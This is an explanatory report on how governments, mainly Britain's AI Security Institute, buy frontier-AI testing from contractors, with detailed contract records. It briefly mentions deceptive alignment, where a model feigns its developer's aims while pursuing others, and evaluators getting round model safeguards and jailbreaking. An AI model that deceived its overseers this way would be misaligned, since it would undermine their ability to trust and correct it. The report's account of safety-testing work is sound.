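# Outsourcing government AI model testing to contractors and third-party evaluators

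## Why governments buy in AI model testing, and what can be bought

Several governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could endanger the public. For instance, they test whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Such a test, called an evaluation, consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them, and a way of grading its output. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, which happens before a model's public release and depends on the developer for access. Public bodies do some of the work with their own staff and buy the rest from nonprofit research groups, national laboratories, consultancies and commercial testing firms. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests models and is neither their developer nor a government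 body.

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, soon became the AI Safety Institute, and took its current name in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading systems before release, informs policymakers and funds outside research. A 2025 ministerial letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, directed it to focus on the most serious risks and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. AISI has no legal right to see a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences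 against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation. That month the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory access among the gaps in British rules.

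The American body is part of NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. It started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, when the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main contact in government and the lead on unclassified tests for national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements. According to NIST, the first two, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, built on promises that developers had already made to the Biden administration. Both continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots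 toward safety*. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations. A newer White House framework governs releases, but the administration has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

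Unlike the other two, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and to require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access. Article 92 also allows the Commission to outsource the evaluation by appointing independent experts to do it.

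### The steps of an evaluation

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help a person with some biology training but no weapons experience produce a dangerous virus. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its first year of testing, covers most of what such a test would require.

The work starts with a threat model, a written account of who might do harm and where the AI model could help them. For the biology test, that means choosing an attacker, listing the stages between the intention and a usable pathogen, and identifying where such attackers usually fail. Outside virologists can list the stages, but they cannot say who is actually trying or how far those people have got. Detailed risk modelling often needs this kind of highly sensitive information, and AISI says only state-backed evaluators can use it, so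 this step stays mostly with the state.

Then someone has to write the tasks. Evaluators cannot safely test whether a model helps to cause an outbreak, so they use harmless stand-ins, such as asking the model why a routine cell culture failed. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade. Open questions give a fuller picture, but each needs a rubric that lists the components of a right answer. Domain experts also have to check that success on the stand-in is relevant to the real danger. This is probably the easiest step to buy, because it is specialist labour that yields a product the buyer can inspect.

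A score on those tasks means little without a human baseline. AISI raises several design choices, each of which can affect the result: whether to compare the model with novices or working virologists, whether participants may search the internet, how long they get, whether they are paid to do well, and who checks that they are paying attention. The most demanding comparison is an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. AISI does not think uplift studies are practical for every danger, because they take so long and need such careful design. Their methods are still unsettled, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for them until 22 February 2027. A supplier with a laboratory and a pool of volunteers can run such a study, but a government office seldom has either.

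Running the model is hard because evaluators have to bring out its full ability, which they call elicitation. They vary the prompts and settings, give the model extra training on the subject, get round its safeguards, and build software that lets it use tools. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Tuning these methods on the test questions can make a model look more capable than it is, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses separate questions for tuning and testing. In the biology test, a public version of the model might refuse many of the questions, which would reveal something about its safeguards but little about what it knows. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and NIST reports that developers frequently supply the US center with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A government can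 hire people who are good at elicitation, but it needs the developer's consent to give them access to these versions.

Grading is easier to outsource. AISI uses a language model to mark open answers against rubrics that experts wrote, and calibrates the model against human experts' marks. A supplier can do both the marking and the calibration, but if it also writes the questions, the buyer has no independent check unless the buyer re-marks a sample.

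Test results have to be interpreted against the threat model. If novices using the model get through a stage of laboratory work that used to stop them, how much that matters depends on whether real attackers get stuck there, and the supplier may not have the clearance to know. A contractor can report the score and how far to trust it, but the government has to combine the score with its own intelligence. AISI's remedy for wishful interpretation is to decide in advance which results would cross a threshold, and to draft the report before the model arrives.

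No government can buy the next step, deciding what to do. AISI and the US center do not make that decision, but they can warn the developer and brief officials. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how little effect this can have. The center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department used export controls to take the model offline, and the center's findings appear to have had little influence on the outcome.

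### Why governments look outside

Few people can do this work, and most of them are not civil servants. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes an "urgent shortage" of government staff with the right expertise, though Horizon has an interest in the claim because it places fellows in federal offices. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a legal think tank's study of how the US could bring in experts during a crisis, gives a more basic reason. AI changes so fast that the most current knowledge tends to belong to people working at the frontier, who are mostly outside government. Federal hiring also typically takes months.

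Pay limits how many technical specialists a government can hire. In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the US center's duties using a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, which comes to about $350,000 per person with overheads. It expected senior researchers and team leaders to need more than the scale allows. Some good people accept less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government on salaries below those in the private sector, and Transformer reports that the US center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. But there are not many of them. The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

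Even a government testing center with more money would still buy in some of its work. IFP estimates that a fully equipped US center would cost $84 million a year. Its budget for the center adds a tenth to staff and overhead costs to pay for contracts and grants, so that the center doesn't have to build every specialism in-house. IFP also expects the center to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests jointly with the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, which already employ people who know about such weapons.

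The need for security clearance further limits who can do the work. The biology test requires people who understand both virology and language models, and some of them must be cleared to read classified information. LawAI recommends faster routes to clearance for such experts, which suggests that the ordinary route is too slow for a crisis.

Finally, the work comes in bursts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned for three tiers of testing, with a worrying result at one tier triggering the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Closer manual testing takes another one to two weeks. The top tier adds full red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help, and sometimes an uplift study. This tier can take several weeks. AISI called the tiers an ideal that it had not yet reached. A developer close to a release may not want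 to wait that long. LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries for these bursts would cost too much. It proposes that the government sign agreements in advance, including "zero-hour" contracts that it activates only when needed.

Buying help after the model arrives is usually too late, since arranging the contract could easily take longer than the test. A government can order questions, rubrics and baselines months ahead, and AISI prepares its evaluations in full before it gets a model, but elicitation can't start until the model arrives.

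### Ways to pay for help

Speed and control both depend on the legal form of the deal. The main forms are these:

- A grant pays for research that the recipient has proposed, and the government gets knowledge from it more than a product made to order. AISI's Challenge Fund, for example, offers up to £200,000 a project, according to the UK government.
- A contract pays for work that the buyer has specified, with terms on price, deadlines, secrecy and ownership. Buyers normally invite competing bids. If the buyer simply chooses a supplier, the contract is a direct award.
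- A call-off is a contract awarded among suppliers already admitted to a standing list. It is faster than a full tender, because the checks on suppliers and most of the terms are already in place.
- A basic ordering agreement (BOA) is an American device that fixes terms in advance so that later orders can go out quickly. It does not itself commit any money.
- A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) sets up joint research between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it may not pay the partner.
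- An agreement between agencies lets one public body pay another for work, in the US often under a law called the Economy Act. It is a common way to reach the national laboratories, most of which are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs): outside organisations run them for an agency and accept limits on their other work.

The agreements through which developers give AISI and the US center access to models are promises to cooperate. The government buys nothing under them, so they belong to none of these classes.

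### The case for and the case against

The strongest argument for outsourcing is that a small state team working alone has to leave some dangers untested or rely on developers' claims about them. Outside evaluators can check those claims. The AI Security Institute argues that independent tests give a fuller picture than developers may get alone, and that the science improves when many groups work on the same problem in different ways. People who write virology questions for a living should write better ones than an official new to the subject, and if they sell to several governments, those governments share the cost. On this view, the state still sets the threat model, interprets the results and makes the decision, and it outsources only the steps whose output it can check.

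Cavanaugh and Camilleri also make an economic argument. They want AISI to help set requirements for government purchases, and Britain's accreditation service to certify the firms that meet them, so that public demand supports a domestic testing industry. That may be good for British firms, but it is not in itself a reason to expect better tests.

The strongest argument against outsourcing is that the steps of testing are hard to separate cleanly. An official who has never written a rubric will struggle to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a weak test. This problem is worst for elicitation, because when a contractor reports finding nothing, the government cannot see what the contractor did not try. The supplier also learns more from each contract than the government does, so each purchase is harder to judge than the last. AISI says that third-party tests often have legitimacy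 because the tester has no conflict of interest, but a supplier that also sells to developers may have one. Outsourcing also increases the number of people who know dangerous or commercially secret information, which AISI tries to keep small with named lists and code names. When a finding turns out to be wrong, the government and its supplier can each blame the other.

The strength of this objection depends on who remains inside government. In the Transformer comparison, AISI has almost six times the funding of the US center and more than three times the staff, and the developers' published reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US center. This fits the view that a testing body needs strong staff of its own, though AISI also buys outside help, and some American findings may never appear in a public document.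 AISI also wrote Inspect, the open-source software that it and many other evaluators use to run their tests. If a supplier delivers its questions in Inspect's format, AISI can rerun them itself, which would remove much of the worry about unchecked work but would not address a conflict of interest.

Members of Congress disagree on the same question. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from late 2026. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If those auditors come from the same small pool that governments buy from, governments will pay more and find it harder to hire a supplier that doesn't also work for a developer.

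Whether an arrangement was good therefore depends on the answers to four questions. Did the government buy a set of test questions, a laboratory study, access to experts, or a judgement about risk? How quickly did the help arrive compared with the pace of model releases? Who else pays the supplier, and do they include the companies whose models it tests? Who owns the tasks, the data and the report, and who is responsible if the result proves wrong?

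## Britain's first testing partners and uncompeted contracts, 2023–24

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth gave these figures in the Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Britain was due to host the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, and the Taskforce wanted to present its own research there, so it recruited researchers and signed up outside organisations at the same time. It named six partners on 7 September, added three in October, and reached eleven on 30 October, 18 weeks after it began.

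### The eleven partners

ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, was probably the partner with the most experience testing unreleased models. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The Taskforce asked it to assess risks just beyond the frontier at the time. The Taskforce also brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and a team at RAND, a nonprofit research institute. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo Research, which studies deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.

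Two partners worked on biology and misuse. Faculty, a British AI company, was to find out how much language models could help a novice with bad intentions, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry members for research*. Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy in public health and biodefence, was to study how much the models could speed up the life sciences. Advai, also British, looked for weaknesses in AI systems. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, covered cyberattacks.

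The other three did less testing. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two co-founders to help design tests of social effects, and the Center for AI Safety provided links to other scientists. OpenMined, which builds open-source tools for managing access to data and models, was to supply technical infrastructure for research.

"Partner" therefore covered several kinds of relationship, including paid contracts and loans of staff. Some people connected to the partners also had ties to the companies under test. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits work, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC Evals' parent organisation, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and had run a research team at OpenAI. The Frontier AI Taskforce argued that a "neutral third party" should develop the tests, so that AI companies would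 not assess their own models. In 2023 it would have been hard to find people who had tested a frontier model without working with its developer, and the Taskforce disclosed these ties. It promised in its report that its appointments would follow DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy, but did not extend that promise to partner organisations.

The work was scheduled around the summit, where the Taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Faculty's contract ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit closed, according to Contracts Finder (2023), a government register of contracts.

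### The Gryphon and FutureHouse awards

By January 2024 the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and DSIT signed a new round of contracts to support it. Two were for biology work or went to a biology firm.

Gryphon had already done a small job for the Taskforce, worth £52,776, according to Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*, a compilation of public records. The new contract was worth £267,618. DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) describes it only as "analysis and research" for the institute's safety programmes and dates it 23 January. The Contracts Finder entry (2024) instead lists an award on 15 December and a start on 15 January. If both sources are right, Gryphon started work eight days before the contract was concluded.

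In March the price rose to £392,487 and the end date moved from 11 March to 8 April (DSIT, *Variation to "Analysis and Research"*, 2024). The underlying dollar price rose by exactly half, from $334,523 to $501,785, and so did the length, from eight weeks to twelve. This looks more like buying a team's time at a fixed weekly rate than buying a finished set of tests.

The second supplier, FutureHouse, is a research organisation in San Francisco and was not one of the eleven partners. DSIT paid it £235,084 for "tool-enabled bio evals", which are biology tests in which the model can use software, for instance to search a database or edit a DNA sequence. Contracts Finder (2024) lists the award date as 15 January and the contract period as eight weeks, from 5 February to 1 April. The full notice from DSIT (2024) describes the contract in one sentence and gives the price, "235084", as its title.

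Neither notice specifies who owns the results. If a supplier can reuse government test questions in a public benchmark, developers may train on them, and the government loses a private test it paid for. This matters in FutureHouse's case because it has a public benchmark, LAB-Bench. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes how AI developers use parts of LAB-Bench in their own biological risk tests. No public evidence shows that the benchmark shares any questions with FutureHouse's work for AISI.

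### The ground for skipping competition

The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which then governed such purchases, normally required a department to advertise contracts of this size. DSIT relied on an exception in Regulation 32 for services that only one supplier can provide because "competition is absent for technical reasons". The exception applied only if there was no reasonable alternative and the buyer had not shut out competitors by specifying the job too narrowly.

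In the Gryphon and FutureHouse notices, DSIT stated that no other company could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", but did not say what those reasons were. It used the same sentence for Faculty in *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), for Pattern Labs in *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), and for Trail of Bits in both *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) and *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). In all six notices DSIT also ticked a box stating that the purchase fell outside the regulations, in which case it would not have needed an exception. The repetition suggests that DSIT was using a template more than making six separate judgements about the market.

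The claim may still have been true of Gryphon. The firm had advised governments on biological threats for about two decades and had just finished a related study for the same client, so a newcomer would have needed time to catch up. The claim is harder to accept for the whole group, because DSIT had several organisations working on biology or misuse within a few months, and at least some of them could presumably have bid for each other's work. The descriptions are too short for outsiders to tell whether the claim was true.

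Speed seems a more likely motive. Under the 2015 regulations, an open tender took at least 40 days, with 30 for suppliers to prepare electronic bids and ten between choosing a winner and signing the contract. Writing the specification and scoring the bids took additional time. That is a long wait for eight weeks of work. The regulations had a separate exception for extreme urgency, but it covered only events that the buyer could not have foreseen. DSIT did not cite this exception and would have struggled to justify it, because the testing programme was its own.

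A faster route, the call-off, allowed some competition. Trail of Bits' first contract, in July 2023, was a call-off, and work began the day after the closing date (Contracts Finder, 2023). But call-offs are open only to suppliers already on a list, and a firm like FutureHouse may not have been on one.

The table shows ten contracts from this period. Together they come to about £2.6 million, if none of them overlap.

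| Supplier | Work | Value before VAT | Dates | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £164,700 | 24 July to 21 August 2023 | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £88,000 | 4 to 18 September 2023 | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | AI safety research | £487,325 | 5 September to 3 November 2023 | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | Signed 18 September 2023 | DSIT |
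| Advai | AI safety research | £122,870 | 25 September to 20 November 2023 | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | Tests of safeguards | £255,600 | Signed 1 January 2024 | DSIT |
| Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | £392,487 (extended) | 15 January to 8 April 2024 | Contracts Finder |
| GraySwan AI | Safeguards and cyber tests | £128,770 | 29 January to 25 March 2024 | Contracts Finder |
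| Pattern Labs | Cyber tests and advice | £293,151 (extended) | 1 February to 25 April 2024 | Contracts Finder |
| FutureHouse | Biology tests with tools | £235,084 | 5 February to 1 April 2024 | Contracts Finder |

The same register lists a larger direct award from January 2024, worth £1,054,475 over three months. Contracts Finder (2024) describes it as work on several topics, including "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards) and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim).

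Because DSIT skipped competition, it had little to judge the prices against. It listed price as the award criterion in both biology notices, but each contract received only one bid. Gryphon's rate was about $41,800 a week, which would pay for about six specialists at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year each. The price is reasonable if Gryphon assigned a team of that size and quality, but DSIT did not publish the staffing.

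Pattern Labs' contract also grew by exactly half, from £195,434 to £293,151. The 2015 regulations let a buyer add up to 50% to a contract's price for necessary extra work from the same supplier, so DSIT may simply have added the maximum. Each extension avoided another procurement, but it added to the problem by increasing the value of a contract awarded without competition.

DSIT's public explanation was late as well as brief. It published Faculty's award on 4 October 2023, about halfway through the work, so a rival firm could not have objected in time to change much. The rules are now stricter. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a department must prepare a conflicts assessment, publish a transparency notice before it makes a direct award, and normally wait eight working days after the award notice before signing. DSIT followed these steps when it chose an organisation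 to recruit and pay experts for the International AI Safety Report. It announced its intention in *International Resource* (2025) on 23 April 2025 and published the £720,000 award on 19 May. A 26-day wait would have seriously delayed an eight-week testing contract, but it gives competitors and the public a chance to question the choice before the department commits the money.

### What became of the work

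The timing suggests, but does not prove, a link between the two biology contracts and AISI's first published results. FutureHouse finished its contract on 1 April and Gryphon on 8 April. AISI tested five language models that month, all of them already public, and published the results on 20 May (AISI, 2024).

The biology and chemistry part used more than 600 private questions written by experts. Most of the models did about as well as human specialists, who had web search and up to an hour per question. AISI did not name the question writers or mention Gryphon or FutureHouse. Gryphon's scientists could have written some of the questions, but this is a guess based on the firm's expertise and the matching dates.

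FutureHouse's contract fits the published tests less well. AISI described its biology tests as "focused on knowledge retrieval" and did not describe models using tools in them. It said it was still developing longer biology tasks, in which a model must plan and carry out scientific work. FutureHouse's tests may have gone into that later effort, or into tests that AISI never published. AISI later said it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so a supplier's absence from a public document is weak evidence that its work went unused.

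The cyber results are just as hard to trace to a partner. Trail of Bits' first three contracts, worth £658,800 in all, were for cyber evaluations. In May 2024 AISI tested the models on 95 public hacking problems written for students and ten private ones written by experts it did not name. In its first published results, AISI credited only one of its eleven partners, METR, for tasks in which a model works as an agent, such as building a web application. METR had put those tasks online for anyone to use, so AISI could have used them without a partnership.

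On 29 April, three weeks after Gryphon's British contract ended, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join it. DSIT had said publicly in January that only Gryphon could do the job, but by May Gryphon's team worked for one of the world's largest consultancies. The announcement focused on American federal health work, and Deloitte later made its own agreement with the US testing center.

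The sale also changed who else pays the supplier, because Deloitte has far more clients than Gryphon had. Deloitte noted that accounting rules may prevent it from offering some services to companies it audits. If DSIT had needed a thirteenth week of help, it would have had to deal with a new owner and check for new conflicts of interest. How much of Gryphon's knowledge AISI kept depends on what the contract required the firm to hand over, which is not public.

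### Partners and in-house staff

OpenMined presented the partnerships as part of "building state capacity", meaning the government's own ability to do the work. Hogarth used a narrower measure, the combined experience of his research team, which grew from three years in June 2023 to 50 after 11 weeks and 150 after 18. This measure is rough because some members kept jobs elsewhere. Yarin Gal, for example, became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford.

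AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and its *Third progress report* in February 2024. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). That report's list of what the institute had done to build state capacity in its first year includes staff, research directors, an advisory board and a planned office in San Francisco, but none of the contractors.

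The evidence therefore suggests that AISI's lasting ability to test models came more from its staff than from the partners. Most of the contracts lasted about two months, and every one in the table with a published end date was over by the end of May 2024. The staff researchers stayed on and built the software and procedures that AISI kept using. The partners may also have taught a new team what a good biology test looks like or which questions to ask the next supplier. They gave the Taskforce temporary help that was worth paying for in the autumn of 2023, when it had few people of its own and found recruitment its hardest problem.

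The early contracts seem to have built the least in-house capability in biology. In July 2024 DSIT's purchasing team announced another award for biology tests of language models (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). It also paid £210,281 for laboratory-based uplift studies, according to Stotles' *AI Safety Institute*, a listing of public contracts. A year after the Taskforce began, Britain had its own testing team but was still buying much of its biology work from outside.

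## Britain's supplier list and larger evaluation contracts, 2024–26

In July 2024 DSIT awarded the biology contract to Deloitte LLP, Deloitte's British firm, for £400,000. The contract was competed and drew four bids, unlike the direct awards of the previous winter. DDESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, the purchasing team that DSIT shares with the energy department, ran the competition through RM6200, the government's standing list of AI suppliers. By the end of 2025 DSIT had signed eight more competed contracts to support AISI, seven of them call-offs. Together with the Deloitte contract, these were worth up to £16.7 million, compared with about £2.6 million for the ten earlier contracts.

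### From admission to award

RM6200 is a "dynamic purchasing system", a list that suppliers can join at any time. The Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buyer, opened it in September 2020. A firm registers online, and the agency assesses it against published criteria for finances and technical ability. Being admitted does not guarantee a firm any work. In November 2025 the agency extended the list to February 2029 to give itself time to design a replacement, as it explained in *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2025).

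The agency, now called the Government Commercial Agency (GCA), explains how buyers use the list in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The department chooses filters that describe what it needs and downloads a list of all matching suppliers. It has two working days to use the download, because new suppliers may be joining. It then invites those suppliers to bid against a detailed specification in a mini-competition. GCA warns that leaving out an eligible supplier could break procurement rules. The department scores the bids and awards a contract of up to four years.

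The department can reuse the agency's checks and terms, and it saves time because it does not have to advertise. The terms include schedules on security, background checks, key subcontractors and the handover at the end of a contract, and intellectual property terms written for AI. The list does not speed up writing the specification, reading the bids or getting approval inside the department.

### Paying others to buy tests

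In the autumn of 2024 AISI wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". DSIT paid Smarter Society, a small London company, £2.3 million to administer a fund that would pay outsiders to write evaluation tasks. Bids closed on 9 October 2024, and the company started work on 21 October, according to DSIT (2025). The contract, which ran until 31 March 2025, also mentioned research on when models refuse harmful requests and how users get round those refusals. DSIT did not publish how much of the £2.3 million was the company's fee.

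At least part of the fund probably paid for the *evals bounty* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in the same months. Individuals and organisations could propose tests of whether a model can act on its own in risky ways, such as copying itself across the internet. AISI also offered to buy or license "scaffolds", software that gives a model tools and helps it recover from errors. Applicants with a promising test design received £2,000 for computing costs. If the finished test met AISI's criteria, they could expect between £3,000 and £15,000, based on £100 to £200 per hour of development. The last submissions were due on 15 March 2025, 16 days before Smarter Society's contract ended. AISI does not mention the company on the bounty page, so the only evidence for the link is the matching dates and purpose. At £17,000 a test (£2,000 plus £15,000), the whole £2.3 million would have bought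 about 135 tests, so the fund probably had other uses too.

The bounty reached people who were not on the supplier list, because anyone with a good idea for a test could enter. AISI owed the full payment only if the test worked, and could then run it without the person who wrote it. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, required outsiders to build their tests in Inspect with automatic scoring. They had to show that a model or a person could complete at least one sample, and to include a distinctive string of characters so that AISI could detect whether the test had ended up in a model's training data. AISI then took over maintenance and kept the test in a private collection.

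AISI's technical staff had to review every submission and give feedback, so the bounty saved them less time than one might expect from the payments. AISI kept the tests private, but each test's author still knew what was in it.

In December 2024 DSIT hired a second intermediary, the consultancy Capgemini, for £1.875 million over about 15 weeks. DSIT (2025) described the role as a "Strategic Business Partner" to support AISI as it contracted a series of partners to develop evaluations. Within two months, DSIT had committed almost £4.2 million to two companies hired to help AISI buy from others. DSIT did not name the eventual test writers in either notice, so the public cannot check whether any of them also worked for a developer.

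Both contracts ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, as did Faculty's contract, described below. The annual budget probably influenced the timing at least as much as the pace of model releases did.

### Help with threat models

Faculty, which had worked for the Taskforce in 2023, received £298,630 for work between November 2024 and March 2025. Its job was to survey how an attacker could misuse selected closed models, whose inner workings the developers keep private, and the safeguards against such misuse. According to DSIT (2024), AISI needed the survey for its threat models.

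This part of threat modelling probably did not need secret intelligence. The rest does, which is why it stays within government. A contractor can list the weak points of a commercial chatbot without knowing which criminals are trying to exploit them. AISI's Safeguards team could then combine the list with whatever it knew about real attackers.

RAND Europe's contract was even further from testing a particular model. DSIT paid RAND Europe £348,959 to develop ways of identifying and monitoring risks from critical infrastructure's growing dependence on advanced AI, with work running from 5 January to 6 July 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Government departments and regulators were to use the methods to prepare for those risks, so this contract is also threat modelling.

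In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI, a small Paris organisation, £63,543 to review AISI's methods for assessing risk, which affect how AISI interprets its test results. An outside review may well be useful, but DSIT chose SaferAI without competition, again citing "technical reasons" (DSIT, 2025). The review would be more credible if someone other than AISI's own department had picked the reviewer.

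### Who does the work behind the £5 million contract

Rethink Priorities was already a supplier when it won the largest cyber contract. DSIT had announced a £155,012 award to it, made without competition, in *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024). A £545,000 call-off contract followed, running from December 2024 to September 2025. According to DSIT (2025), it paid for "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Each exercise was to test one of the skills needed for a real attack.

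AISI already had reasons to want custom tests. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that traditional exercises of this kind were too simple and poorly represented defenders who monitor a network. AISI was therefore moving to "cyber ranges", which simulate whole networks.

On 1 July 2025 DSIT signed a much larger contract with Rethink Priorities UK to research and evaluate models' cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20%, and "social value" (wider benefits to society) for 10%.

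These weights favour expertise over a low price. If price is scored by a common formula, in which the cheapest bid gets all 20 points and the others get points in proportion, a bidder that charges twice as much as the cheapest loses ten points. It can make them up by winning an extra seventh of the quality points. With 18 bids, DSIT could also compare several approaches, which it could not do when Gryphon or FutureHouse was the only bidder. The official notice lists the purchase as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition" because a call-off needs no public advertisement, so readers could mistake it for a direct award.

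The contract covers at least the task-writing step, and research on the risks and how to reduce them. AISI's own staff run the most sensitive tests. The job advertisement *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* describes pre-deployment testing of frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as part of the team's daily work.

Rethink Priorities is better known for research on animal welfare, global health and charitable giving than for testing AI models. It also acts as a "fiscal sponsor" for other groups, which work under its legal identity. In *Special Projects*, it offers to handle their contracts and invoices and to employ their staff through its British or American entities.

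One of those groups was Apollo Research, an evaluator that had become a Taskforce partner in October 2023. *Rethink Priorities* (kierangreig, 2023), a call for new projects to sponsor, lists Apollo among the projects already sponsored. Apollo still had a fiscal sponsor in January 2026, when it announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026).

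Apollo is therefore the most likely team behind the £5 million contract, but the evidence is circumstantial. Apollo is mainly known for studying deception by models, which fits the work on autonomy better than the work on hacking. Rethink Priorities also sponsored other technical groups, such as Truthful AI, and it could have recruited specialists. DSIT named no subcontractor in its notice, but if a sponsored team did the work, there may not have been one, because the team's members would legally have been employees of Rethink Priorities.

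The answer affects who else pays the people doing the tests. Apollo attributes its change of status partly to fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and it is setting up a team to sell software that monitors AI agents. A conflict check limited to Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit, could miss those interests. Apollo published its own norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025, almost five months after DSIT signed the contract. If Apollo was the team, then when it left, DSIT also had to choose between transferring the contract to a new company and keeping a supplier whose specialists had gone. The standard terms of RM6200 have schedules on key staff and key subcontractors, which should help DSIT, but not the public, find out who is doing the work.

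### Chemistry tests and human participants

DSIT bought the chemistry tests through a full tender. On 13 August 2024 it published *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (DSIT, 2024), which offered a 12-month contract worth £950,000, with an optional six-month extension. It received three bids and signed with Deloitte on 10 February 2025.

DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) covers more steps of an evaluation than any of the other contracts. The department asked for questions or tasks, rubrics, expert human baselines and expert grading. The supplier also had to support uplift studies in biology and help calibrate AISI's automatic grader. Deloitte expected to pay a subcontractor £85,500, about 9% of the contract's value, for laboratory studies.

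AISI kept some control by promising detailed guidance for each item. But the same supplier was writing the questions, setting the marking scheme and providing the experts whose marks would calibrate the grader. DSIT did not mention independent re-marking in either notice.

It is also unclear how much access the contract gave AISI to the scientists at Gryphon, an American firm that Deloitte had bought in April 2024. The British firm Deloitte LLP holds the contract, and DSIT did not publish who staffed it.

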